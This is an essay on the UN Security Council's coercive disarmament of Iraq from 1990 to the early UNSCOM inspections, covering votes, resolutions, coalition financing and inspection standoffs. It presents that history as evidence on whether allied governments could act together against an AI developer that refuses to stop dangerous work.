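# The disarmament of Iraq under Security Council mandates, 1991–2003, as a model for enforcement against AI developers

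## How the Security Council authorizes enforcement, and what it demanded of Iraq

Between 1991 and 2003 the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council sent inspectors to find and destroy the weapons and kept a trade embargo on the country in the meantime. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and its allies threatened force and several times used it. This is the best-documented case of governments disarming a state under international authority and against its will. It therefore offers some evidence on whether allied governments would act together against an AI developer that refused to stop work they judged too dangerous to continue.

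The comparison is imperfect because Iraq was a state that had invaded its neighbour and lost a war, whereas a defiant developer (a company or state project that continues AI work after governments have demanded that it stop) may have attacked nobody. But the Iraq record shows how governments behave once they have agreed that a programme is dangerous and must keep agreeing for years on what to do about it.

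### Fifteen members, nine votes, five vetoes

The United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat in December 1991. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

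Each member of the Council has one vote. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting no. A draft can also fail without a veto if seven of the fifteen members do not vote for it. Even when all five permanent members support a draft, it still needs the votes of four of the ten elected members.

The Security Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27 of the Charter, read literally, requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The voting record for the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1284 (1999)*, which created a new inspectorate for Iraq, shows that it passed in December 1999 by 11 votes to none, with China, France and Russia abstaining. China had also abstained on the authorization of war in November 1990, as the UN Security Council's *Security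 Council resolution 678 (1990)* records. Abstaining lets a permanent member allow a measure through without endorsing it, but the measure then lacks the backing of states whose help it may later need.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. A permanent member may therefore veto enforcement measures against itself, an ally, or a company on its territory. Iraq had no veto, and in 1990 and 1991 no permanent member was willing to use one on its behalf.

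### From a finding of danger to the use of force

Chapter VII of the UN Charter empowers the Security Council to bind states, impose sanctions and authorize force. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, it must make this finding before it takes any enforcement measure. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the Council can apply the term to anything, as long as nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it.

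Article 41 covers measures short of force. The Council may have states cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the target. Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land, which the Council may take if it considers that Article 41 measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". Because the Council may act on a judgment that those measures "would be inadequate", it need not try sanctions before it turns to force.

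Member states agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement under Chapter VII. The duty to carry out the Council's decisions falls on states, so the Council reaches a person or a firm only through governments. In October 1997, for example, it threatened to oblige all states to refuse entry to Iraqi officials responsible for obstructing the inspectors (United Nations, 1997).

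After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council took these steps in under four months. On the day of the invasion, it condemned the attack and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Four days later, the UN Security Council (1990) imposed economic sanctions under Chapter VII. On 29 November, it authorized force.

The UN Security Council has no troops of its own. Article 43 of the UN Charter was meant to provide them. Under it, members undertake to make troops available through special agreements, to be negotiated "as soon as possible", but no state has ever concluded one. The Council instead authorizes willing states to use measures, including force, that would otherwise be unlawful. In *Resolution 678 (1990)*, the model for this practice, it authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq complied by 15 January 1991.

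An authorization of this kind permits states to fight but does not require them to. The Council asked all states for "appropriate support". It named no commander, set no expiry date for the permission, and demanded only that the states doing the fighting keep it regularly informed. After the vote, the coalition led by the United States controlled the war. The Council would have needed a new decision to withdraw the permission, and the United States or the United Kingdom could have vetoed it.

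The authorized aims were also broad. The coalition could act to enforce the demand that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore peace and security "in the area". In 2003 British and American lawyers relied on this wording to argue that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire had revived the 1990 authorization (the "revival argument").

### The terms of April 1991

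The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. The terms for a formal ceasefire followed on 3 April in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to accept, unconditionally and under international supervision, the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of:

- all chemical and biological weapons, with the stocks of agents, the laboratories and the factories behind them;
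- all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, with their major parts and the plants that made or repaired them;
- anything related to nuclear weapons, including facilities for research and development, with weapon-usable nuclear material going into the custody of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Iraq also had to promise never to rebuild any of this and to accept long-term monitoring with no set end date. The reasons the Council gave included Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons, its unprovoked missile attacks, and reports that it had sought material for a nuclear weapon in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq could keep its shorter-range missiles and its conventional army, but the Council banned all arms sales to it.

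The timetable allowed only about three months for the main work. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. The Secretary-General had forty-five days to draw up an inspection plan, and once the Council approved it, Iraq had another forty-five to hand over its chemical and biological weapons and destroy its missiles. This schedule was realistic only if Iraq declared everything at the outset. Iraq did not, and inspectors were still at work in 1998.

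Besides disarmament, the UN Security Council required Iraq to respect its border with Kuwait, return stolen property, help trace missing people, renounce terrorism and pay compensation out of its oil revenue. These wider demands mattered for the embargo because the Council set different conditions for lifting its two halves. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. For the ban on selling goods to Iraq, which exempted medicine and food, the Council promised only a review every two months that would take account of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". The Iraqi government could work out what it had to do to end the first ban, but the condition for ending the second was open to almost any reading.

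The clause on oil was the nearest thing in the resolution to an assurance, a credible promise that the pressure will end if the target complies. It was weak because the embargo had no expiry date and could end only if the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. A single permanent member could keep the embargo in force by blocking that agreement, a power known as the reverse veto. Four years later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 986 (1995)* let states buy up to $1 billion of Iraqi oil every ninety days to pay for humanitarian needs, but the reverse veto over the embargo remained.

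### Disarmament by coercion

Iraq consented in form when it accepted the terms on 6 April 1991, but the Council had made the ceasefire depend on that acceptance, and coalition troops were still on Iraqi soil. The Council had linked their departure to the arrival of UN observers on the border. Charles Duelfer's essay *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* considers whether the Iraqi model could serve at the end of the war with Iran. Duelfer, who was deputy chairman of the first inspectorate, writes that the inspections in Iraq were "not arms control, but coercive disarmament".

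Coercive disarmament is imposed on a state under threat, unlike arms control, which a state accepts freely. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by choice, and under that treaty IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material it declared. Members of such a treaty share its duties and may withdraw on notice. Resolution 687 placed its disarmament duties on Iraq alone and had no exit clause. Inspectors could choose sites beyond those Iraq declared, and the embargo would stay until the Council was satisfied.

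The agreement was also a ceasefire rather than a peace treaty, so, as Duelfer points out, military enforcement could resume if Iraq failed to comply. A violation serious enough to release the other side from its own commitments is legally called a material breach. The central legal dispute of the next twelve years was whether only the Council could declare one, or whether the United States and its allies could do so themselves.

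Three bodies did the inspecting:

- The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998, and chose the undeclared sites for nuclear inspection as well.
- The IAEA, which checks civil nuclear programmes around the world, handled the nuclear side with UNSCOM's help.
- The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, but inspected in Iraq only from November 2002 to March 2003.

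UNSCOM's mandate allowed it to do "anything, anywhere in Iraq", as Duelfer described it, but the inspectors still depended every working day on Iraqi officials, who controlled the roads, the gates and the archives. The UN also limited the inspectors' legal right of access at eight presidential sites by agreeing to special procedures there in a 1998 memorandum, which is included in *Iraq-Kuwait*, the US Congressional Research Service's compilation of the resolutions.

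Duelfer finds it hard to imagine another arrangement like UNSCOM, which worked under the Council but with a very strong American element. The IAEA could not easily take its place, because it must answer to a wide range of member states, some of which have vetoes.

### The main resolutions

The table lists the votes as for, against and abstaining. The 1991 figures come from the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1991 (in reverse chronological order)*.

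| Resolution | Date | Vote | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 661 | 6 August 1990 | 13–0–2 (Cuba and Yemen abstaining) | Imposes the trade and financial embargo |
| 678 | 29 November 1990 | 12–2–1 (Cuba and Yemen against, China abstaining) | Authorizes force if Iraq does not comply by 15 January 1991 |
| 687 | 3 April 1991 | 12–1–2 (Cuba against, Ecuador and Yemen abstaining) | Sets the ceasefire terms, including disarmament |
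| 707 | 15 August 1991 | 15–0–0 | Demands immediate and unconditional access for inspectors |
| 715 | 11 October 1991 | 15–0–0 | Approves the plans for long-term monitoring |
| 986 | 14 April 1995 | 15–0–0 | Allows limited oil sales to pay for humanitarian needs |
| 1134 | 23 October 1997 | 10–0–5 (China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstaining) | Threatens travel bans on officials who obstruct inspectors |
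| 1154 | 2 March 1998 | 15–0–0 | Endorses the memorandum on presidential sites and warns of "severest consequences" |
| 1205 | 5 November 1998 | 15–0–0 | Condemns Iraq's decision to end cooperation with UNSCOM |
| 1284 | 17 December 1999 | 11–0–4 (China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining) | Replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC |
| 1441 | 8 November 2002 | 15–0–0 | Finds Iraq in material breach and offers a last chance to comply |

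The Council expressly authorized a war only in Resolution 678. After 1991 its members found it easier to agree on what Iraq had done wrong than on a penalty. In 1997 the threat of travel bans, a mild sanction by Chapter VII standards, received ten votes, one more than the minimum. A year later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Decision to Cease Cooperation with UNSCOM* (1998), all fifteen members called Iraq's conduct a "flagrant violation" of Resolution 687 but imposed no new penalty.

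Resolutions 1154 and 1441 look like exceptions because the Council unanimously threatened Iraq in both. Members could agree on those threats partly because the wording did not settle whether states could use force after a further breach without another Council vote (the question of "automaticity"). The table also leaves out drafts that never reached a vote. In March 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain stopped seeking another resolution before the invasion, so there is no recorded vote on the most disputed decision of the period.

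## 1990–1991: how the votes for force and for the disarmament terms were won

After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council took almost four months to authorize a war. The United States and its allies needed part of that time to move troops to the Gulf. They spent the rest winning votes, which Washington secured by accepting delay and softer wording and by doing favours for particular governments.

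### The August dispute over Iraq's tankers

The Soviet Union, Iraq's long-time ally and arms supplier, held a veto. On the day of the invasion it issued two short statements, one criticizing Iraq and the other suspending arms deliveries, according to the foreign-policy journal Russia in Global Affairs. It also voted for Resolution 660, which demanded that Iraq withdraw. The resolution passed with 14 votes, with Yemen not taking part, but agreement on enforcing it was harder to reach.

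The embargo of 6 August left open whether navies could stop ships by force, and Iraqi tankers kept sailing. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted to go after them at once. Thomas Pickering, then US ambassador to the UN, recalled in an interview for the diplomatic oral-history project ADST (2015) that American commanders did too, "regardless of whether we had a Security Council resolution or not". France and the Soviet Union objected that the embargo resolution did not authorize force and that Iraq might retaliate and start a war. According to Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs*, a study of why powerful states work through international organizations, the US secretary of state, James Baker, persuaded President George H. W. Bush to wait by arguing that acting alone would lose the United States Soviet support, and perhaps the vote.

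For at least ten days, the Soviet Union held up a resolution allowing navies to use force against ships that refused inspection. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had finally decided that relations with the United States mattered more than fading influence in the Middle East. On 24 August Gorbachev warned Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, that evading the Council's demands would bring "additional measures". The Council passed the resolution, numbered 665, the next day. The Americans had wanted the phrase "minimum use of force", which could have covered almost anything, but China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances".

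Thatcher warned that going back to the Council for permission to attack Iraq itself would "risk amendments". But Thompson notes that by November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of supporting an offensive. The United States could have fought without a resolution, but with far fewer partners.

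### What the Soviet Union and France wanted

The Los Angeles Times' *Plea for Soviet Help a Dramatic U.S. Turnabout* reported on the day of the Helsinki summit in September that Gorbachev hoped for American help with a collapsing economy. At the summit, he also sought an assurance that American troops would leave the Gulf as soon as possible after the conflict. At home, conservatives and the military disliked appearing to follow Washington, and the war in Afghanistan had left little support for another intervention. Gorbachev complained that Baker was asking for approval of American force "against a long-time ally of the Soviet Union".

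*Monday, October 29, 1990*, an entry in the Institute for Palestine Studies' daily chronology, reports that Gorbachev was still calling a military solution unacceptable. Yet on the same day the Soviet Union joined a 13–0 vote that held Iraq liable for war damage and warned of further measures. Baker flew to Moscow on 7 November, and Bush met Gorbachev in Paris later that month without securing a commitment. An analysis from the Washington Institute, an American research group, attributed the remaining difference between the two governments to tactics and timing, and events within days supported that view.

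France was cautious partly because it hoped Iraq would still be strong enough to trade with after the crisis, and its defence minister warned of American "hegemonic temptations" in the region. France and the Soviet Union would vote for force only if there was a pause before any attack. The United States wanted an early deadline and the Soviets asked for 31 January, so the Council settled on a French compromise of 15 January. The Soviets also pressed for milder language, and the final text refers to "all necessary means" without mentioning war or force.

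The Soviet Union voted to authorize force but did not commit troops. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said afterwards that memories of Afghanistan and of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia weighed against sending them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Gives Iraq Until Jan. 15 to Leave Kuwait or Face War* (1990).

### China's abstention

China had voted for sanctions because they fell short of force. Its officials said they favoured an Arab solution and opposed military action by the superpowers in the Middle East. But China also wanted to end the isolation that Western governments had imposed after the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989. It was pressing Washington to lift restrictions on World Bank loans and on sales of arms and technology.

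In the week of the vote, the Bush administration eased its limits on high-level contacts so that the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, could visit Washington the day after the vote. No senior Chinese official had received such an invitation since the Tiananmen Square massacre. In return, the administration wanted China to vote for the resolution. Qian announced before the vote that China would neither support the resolution nor veto it, and a US official told the Los Angeles Times, "We'd hoped for more".

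### The elected members

With China abstaining, the resolution needed votes from five of the ten elected members. It got eight: Canada, Colombia, Ethiopia, Finland, Ivory Coast, Malaysia, Romania and Zaire. In the two weeks before the vote, Baker travelled across three continents to meet officials from all fourteen other Council members. Thompson writes that these efforts included concessions and side-payments.

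Some of the eight also wanted limits on the war. Malaysia's foreign minister said military action should not go beyond freeing Kuwait and warned against "the virtual destruction of Iraq". Canada and Colombia stressed the pause, which let them present the vote as a last chance for peace.

Cuba condemned the invasion but refused to support what it called "a virtual declaring of war". Baker met Cuba's foreign minister in New York, the first publicly acknowledged contact at that level in more than thirty years, but Cuba still voted no.

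Yemen, the only Arab state on the Council and the poorest in the Arab world, wanted to give sanctions more time. Its ambassador, Abdalla Ashtal, objected that the resolution authorizing force was "so broad and vague" that it went beyond enforcing the earlier resolutions. After Ashtal voted no, a US diplomat told him it was "the most expensive 'no' vote you ever cast", and an open microphone carried the remark through the building, according to an opinion article published by Common Dreams (2010). The United States then cut its aid to Yemen. The resolution had passed with three votes to spare, so the punishment made sense mainly as a warning to other governments. In April 1991 Yemen abstained on the disarmament terms instead of voting no, but any link to the aid cut is a guess.

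### The limits Washington accepted

The deadline gave Iraq more than six weeks' notice of a possible attack. American planners had wanted to keep the date open, and Bush worried in early January that the Iraqi army was using the time to dig in and that more Americans would die as a result. The antiwar movement in the United States also gained strength while the coalition waited. Baker kept one exception, which would end the pause early if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or abused its foreign hostages.

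Washington also narrowed its war aims. Early in the crisis, its options had included invading Iraq and removing Saddam Hussein. The Arab governments whose support it needed would not accept that, and Thompson argues that the United States had to drop that aim to get agreement in the Council. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed. He had other reasons to stop, including the cost of an occupation and the fear of a power vacuum, so it is hard to say how much the resolutions alone restrained the United States.

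The resolution set the 15 January deadline, but the limited aim appeared only in public statements and private understandings. Ashtal was right that the text was broad, which allowed American and British lawyers to invoke it again in 2003.

The coalition stopped fighting on 28 February with Saddam Hussein still in power. Disarming Iraq would therefore depend on the cooperation of the government that had built the weapons.

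### Who fought and who paid

The United States supplied about two thirds of the coalition's troops at their peak. The table's troop numbers come from the Institute of Medicine's *Gulf War Veterans* (2001). Its figures for pledges cover cash and goods promised to the United States. They come from Conahan's *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991), testimony to Congress from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US government's auditor.

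| Country | Troops | Pledged to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 541,400 (peak) | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 100,000 | $16.8 billion |
| United Kingdom | 45,400 | – |
| Egypt | 33,600 | – |
| France | 14,600 | – |
| Syria | 14,500 | – |
| Morocco | 13,000 | – |
| Kuwait | 9,900 | $16.0 billion |
| United Arab Emirates | 4,300 | $4.1 billion |
| South Korea | 200 | $0.4 billion |
| Germany | number unknown | $6.6 billion |
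| Japan | none | $10.1 billion |

Thirty-six countries sent forces, though many sent only medical teams or a few ships. By 1 February 1991, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, 13 countries and the Afghan mujahideen had committed combat forces. Japan's prime minister tried to pass a law allowing Japan to send troops but gave up when the public opposed it, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, November 7, 1990*. Japan then became the third-largest financial contributor.

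Allied pledges of about $54 billion covered almost nine tenths of the extra cost to the United States of fighting the war, which was about $61 billion. Conahan put the full cost above $100 billion, of which the allies paid about half. That total includes some $50 billion to pay, equip and maintain the American force, and up to $10 billion in related costs such as forgiving Egypt's $7 billion debt to the United States. The allies' cash was enough to meet the new spending that Congress faced in 1991 and 1992.

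Most of the promised money arrived, and by April 1992 the United States had received $53.7 billion, according to the GAO's *Foreign and Individual Contributions* (1992). But the pledges had been loosely defined, and Conahan knew of no formal written agreement behind those from Japan and Korea. American officials thought a $9 billion Japanese pledge was for the United States alone, while Japan said it was for the whole coalition. Bush accepted Japan's account in July 1991.

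Saudi Arabia and Kuwait made about three fifths of the pledges. Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait and stood on the Saudi border, and both countries had oil wealth to spend. The European Commission and 24 countries promised a further $16.1 billion in economic aid to states that the embargo had hurt, above all Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. About $8.9 billion of it had arrived by May 1991. Few coalitions have had members so rich and so directly threatened. Without Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the United States would have had to ask much more of its own taxpayers or of distant allies.

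### Resolution 687, paragraph by paragraph

The UN Security Council adopted its ceasefire terms on 3 April 1991, less than five weeks after the fighting stopped. The dates below are calculated from the periods the Council set.

| Paragraphs | What Iraq had to do or accept | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | Respect the border it had agreed with Kuwait in 1963, which the Council undertook to guarantee | Secretary-General reports on marking the border within one month |
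| 5–6 | Accept UN observers in a demilitarized zone, 10 km deep in Iraq and 5 km in Kuwait | Deployment plan within three days |
| 8–9 | Declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles; surrender the weapons and destroy the missiles under supervision | Declaration by 18 April; UN plan by 18 May; completion within 45 days of the Council's approval |
| 10 | Never use, develop, build or acquire them again, and accept monitoring | Monitoring plan by 1 August |
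| 12–13 | Declare its nuclear items, hand weapon-usable material to the IAEA, and accept inspection and monitoring | Same dates |
| 15–19 | Return Kuwaiti property, honour its foreign debts and pay war damages from oil revenue | Proposal for a compensation fund within 30 days |
| 20–29 | Live under the embargo and a ban on arms sales | Regular reviews, with separate rules for imports and exports |
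| 30–32 | Help the Red Cross to trace missing people, and renounce terrorism | None |
| 33 | Notify the UN that it accepts the terms | Ceasefire takes effect on notification |

For the arms listed in paragraph 8, paragraph 9 required Iraq to hand over its chemical and biological weapons to UNSCOM for destruction and to destroy the missiles itself under UNSCOM supervision.

The terms combined orders with softer language. The Council "decides" that Iraq shall disarm, but in paragraphs 7 and 11 it only "invites" Iraq to reaffirm its older treaty promises and to ratify the convention against biological weapons. Paragraph 14 describes Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but places no duty on any other state in the region. The preamble affirms Iraq's sovereignty and notes the coalition's intention to leave as soon as possible. Washington gave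 up little by including such language, and it gave governments wary of American power something to vote for. China, which had abstained on the vote to authorise force, voted for the terms.

Because paragraph 33 of Resolution 687 required Iraq only to accept the terms, the formal ceasefire took effect before Iraq had carried out any of them. Iraq sent its first declaration on 18 April, the last day allowed. According to *UNSCOM*, the United Nations' chronology of the inspections, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme. The denial was false, and the Council had not specified whether breaking the terms would end the ceasefire.

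### Why a defeated aggressor was an easy target

Iraq had openly invaded and occupied another UN member, so Council members could decide that it had broken the rules without weighing secret intelligence or predicting what it might do with its weapons. Even Cuba, which opposed the war and voted against the ceasefire terms, condemned the invasion. Iraq's weapons alone had not united the Council to this degree. In 1988 the Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war but imposed no penalty.

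Iraq's defeat then made disarmament easier to approve. In November 1990, each government had to consider a war without knowing what it would take in lives and money. By April 1991, the coalition had won, other countries had promised to pay much of the bill, and coalition troops stood on Iraqi soil. Voting for Resolution 687 did not commit any member to send soldiers. If Iraq refused the terms, it would have no formal ceasefire with the army that had just beaten it.

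However, the Council had authorized force to free Kuwait, not to disarm Iraq. Resolution 660 demanded only that Iraq withdraw, and several governments had backed force on the understanding that it would go no further than that. The votes of 1990 are therefore little evidence of whether the same members would have fought over the weapons alone. The advantage of April 1991 was also temporary, because the coalition had promised to take its troops home. If Iraq then obstructed the inspectors, the Council's members would have to decide again how much force to support, and they would no longer have the occupation of Kuwait as a reason to use it.

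## 1991–1996: inspections backed by threats

The first UN inspectors reached Iraq in May 1991, and few people expected them to stay long. The Secretary-General had chosen Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat who had chaired international talks on banning chemical weapons, to lead UNSCOM. Ekéus saw the job as technical and planned for six months of work, according to Ekéus and Krasno's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), an oral-history interview. Iraq could sell its oil again once it had disarmed. In a later interview in the same series, also titled *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekéus put the lost income at $30 million a day and said he had assumed that Iraq would hurry.

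Iraq instead hid much of what it had. The inspectors were unarmed and could not force their way into a site, so when Iraqi officials refused them entry, Ekéus had to turn to the Security Council. Until 1996 this usually got them in, though sometimes too late to save the evidence.

### How an inspection worked

The UN and Iraq set out the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters in May 1991. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, interview people, photograph anything, copy any record and take samples out of the country, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007). No international inspection system then existed for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, and UNSCOM worked out many of its procedures on the job.

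The search for an undeclared site often began with a tip from a government's intelligence service or with a photograph. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, which flew over Iraq once or twice a week. Analysts looked for oddities such as a new ventilation system on a factory roof or unusually heavy traffic. German and later Chilean helicopter crews then took closer pictures. Ekéus estimated that nine in ten suspicious places turned out to be innocent at this stage.

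Ekéus then designated the site. Only he could designate sites that Iraq had not declared, even when the IAEA would search them. The Council had arranged it this way partly to keep the IAEA out of political fights. The IAEA was used to friendly dealings with its member governments and presumed them innocent, and its inspectors had given Iraq high marks before the war. Ekéus presumed Iraq guilty until it had accounted for everything.

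Only Ekéus, the mission planner and the operations officer were supposed to know the target in advance. The team trained in Bahrain for a few days, and Ekéus recalled that even its members learned the target only once they were in Iraq. But Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Western intelligence officers ran a briefing centre in Bahrain and told some American and British inspectors in detail what to look for and where. Iraqi officials usually learned the target when the inspectors arrived at the gate.

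At the site, the team watched the exits, listed equipment, took samples, and searched files and computers. National laboratories tested the samples. In several cases only one laboratory tested them, and UNSCOM did not share the samples with Iraq, which disputed some of the results. For interviews, Ekéus hired a cross-examination expert from Scotland Yard. Inspectors questioned Iraqis separately, asked each the same questions, and compared the answers. Iraq then insisted that senior officers sit in, and the officers interrupted or coached the witnesses.

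The inspectors destroyed or removed the banned items they found, or supervised while Iraq destroyed them. They handled most of the chemical weapons at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. Some munitions at the Khamisiyah depot were too dangerous to move, so the inspectors destroyed them there in early 1992, according to FAS.

Permanent monitoring came last. The Council approved the plans in Resolution 715 in October 1991, but Iraq accepted them only in late 1993. Much of the equipment also had civilian uses, and a chemical for making pesticide could also be used to make nerve agent. Inspectors therefore surveyed Iraq's factories and laboratories, tagged important machines, and installed cameras and air samplers. From 1994 a monitoring centre in Baghdad sent out resident teams to check these sites. In 1996 the Council added import controls, and inspectors visited border posts and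 trading companies and checked who in Iraq ended up with sensitive goods.

UNSCOM's work cost little compared with the war. According to UNMOVIC, it had spent close to $120 million by October 1996, mainly from frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions. Governments also lent experts, aircraft and laboratories, mostly free of charge. Even so, UNSCOM nearly ran out of money. That October, Ekéus warned the Council that UNSCOM would have to start closing down in January unless Iraq began selling oil under the humanitarian programme.

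### The Baghdad car park, September 1991

Iraq first blocked a nuclear team in June 1991. While the team's leader, David Kay, argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving from the back. Inspectors chased the convoy by car, and Iraqi guards fired shots to stop them photographing it. The Council responded in August with Resolution 707, which demanded unconditional access.

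In late September, Kay led a raid on two office buildings in Baghdad that US intelligence had identified. About nine tenths of the inspectors were American. They went in before dawn and had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take. At the first building, Iraqi officials refused to let them keep the documents they had found. At the second building the next day, the inspectors refused to hand over the documents, and Iraqi soldiers held the team in the car park for four days.

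During the day, television crews filmed protests that the Iraqi government had organized, and the inspectors thought the cameras gave them some protection. At night the crews left and more soldiers arrived. Kay and Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's deputy head, worried that team members with combat training would fight back if provoked. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, the two men asked the Iraqis to beat only them if it came to a beating.

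In New York, Ekéus kept the Council informed, and the Council issued an ultimatum. Iraq backed down but asked for a list of what the inspectors were taking. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reported that the soldiers withdrew once Kay had signed an agreement on how to compile the list.

Among the documents, an Arabic reader on the team spotted two progress reports on the nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors smuggled out of the country. Kelley writes that these reports guided inspections for years. Inspectors also collected telexes and purchase orders that exposed the foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. The Council's ultimatum worked in time because the inspectors already held the evidence.

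### The Agriculture Ministry, July 1992

On 5 July 1992, Iraq refused to let a team led by Karen Jansen, a US Army major, into the Agriculture Ministry. It called the search "provocative and designed to humiliate the Iraqi government", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors in Standoff at Iraq Ministry*. UNSCOM believed the building held missile records. This time the evidence was still inside, so the inspectors parked at the front and back of the building and watched it day and night.

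Ekéus went to the Council and drafted a statement with the ambassador of Cape Verde, which held the presidency that month, warning Iraq of "serious consequences". In the closed meeting, the new US ambassador, Edward Perkins, suggested dropping those words, and the Council did. Its statement of 6 July still found Iraq in material breach of Resolution 687. But when Ekéus flew to Baghdad, Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told him that Iraq knew every word spoken in the meeting, including the American request, and asked, "Why do you think we should let you in?"

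Ekéus told this to Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, who had not known about the deletion. Scowcroft's assistant, who was in the room, admitted ordering it. Ekéus told Krasno that the administration had been tired after the car park affair and did not want another serious confrontation. By the time it changed course, the inspectors were in danger. A man with a skewer attacked them while Iraqi guards stood by, according to The Independent's *Iraqi attack leads to UN pull-back*. UNSCOM ended the watch after 17 days.

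The United States then threatened to bomb the building. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that, after four days of talks with Ekéus, Iraq agreed to admit six experts from Germany, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Russia. The agreement kept Americans, British and French out of the ministry itself. The new team found nothing, and its German leader, Achim Biermann, said that Iraq might have removed relevant material, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992). Ekéus recalled that there was not a single document in the ministry. Nobody had watched the doors for several days before the search, so Iraq's official press had some reason to declare victory, as it did.

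### The air strikes of January 1993

In the last days of the Bush administration, Iraq tried to stop UNSCOM's flights. Most of the inspectors were in Bahrain for the New Year, and their route back to Baghdad crossed the southern no-fly zone, where American, British and French aircraft kept Iraqi planes from flying. Iraq first threatened to shoot down the UN aircraft, then said it might do so by accident, and finally offered a detour through Jordan.

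Ekéus refused each offer without consulting the Council. The detour would have meant an overnight stop for his transport planes and fewer inspections. The British and French ambassadors thought he should accept the detour, or at least let the Council discuss it. Ekéus complained to Scowcroft. By his account, Bush telephoned President François Mitterrand of France, someone in Washington called the British prime minister, John Major, and the two ambassadors received orders to keep quiet.

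In statements on 8 and 11 January, the Council found Iraq in material breach and warned of serious consequences. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq on 13 January, and further strikes followed within days. One target was a plant linked to the nuclear weapons programme. Ekéus recalled that the Iraqi leadership met the day after that attack and decided that UNSCOM could fly as much as it liked.

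The Council had not voted on using force. On 14 January a journalist asked the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whether he approved of the raid. He replied that it had a mandate from the Council under Resolution 678, the 1990 authorization of force, that it was carried out because Iraq had violated the ceasefire, and that it therefore complied with the UN Charter (United Nations, *Transcript of Press Conference by Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali*, 1993).

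This was an early form of the revival argument. According to Kramer (1993), it surprised UN observers because the United States had justified the raid by citing Resolution 688 (1991), which concerned Iraq's repression of its own people and did not invoke Chapter VII. In the House of Lords, a member asked the British government to quote the words in a UN resolution that allowed the strikes. Baroness Chalker, speaking for the government, instead cited the Council's finding of material breach and the ceasefire terms (Hansard, *HL Deb 26 January 1993 vol 541 cc1131-3*, 1993).

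The Secretary-General cannot settle what a Council resolution means, but his answer gave later American and British lawyers a useful precedent. It was narrower than it looked, because the January 1993 strikes were brief and the whole Council had agreed in the previous week that Iraq was in breach and had agreed to warn it.

### How Ekéus kept the Council together

Ekéus could not threaten Iraq with force himself, and a threat from Washington alone would have let Iraq present UNSCOM as an American tool, so he needed the Council to take a united position. On the first working day of each month he briefed its new president, even when the president came from a small country with little experience of the subject. When Iraq blocked a team, he telephoned the president and the permanent members before dawn. He tried to make sure no member first learned of a problem from the newspapers.

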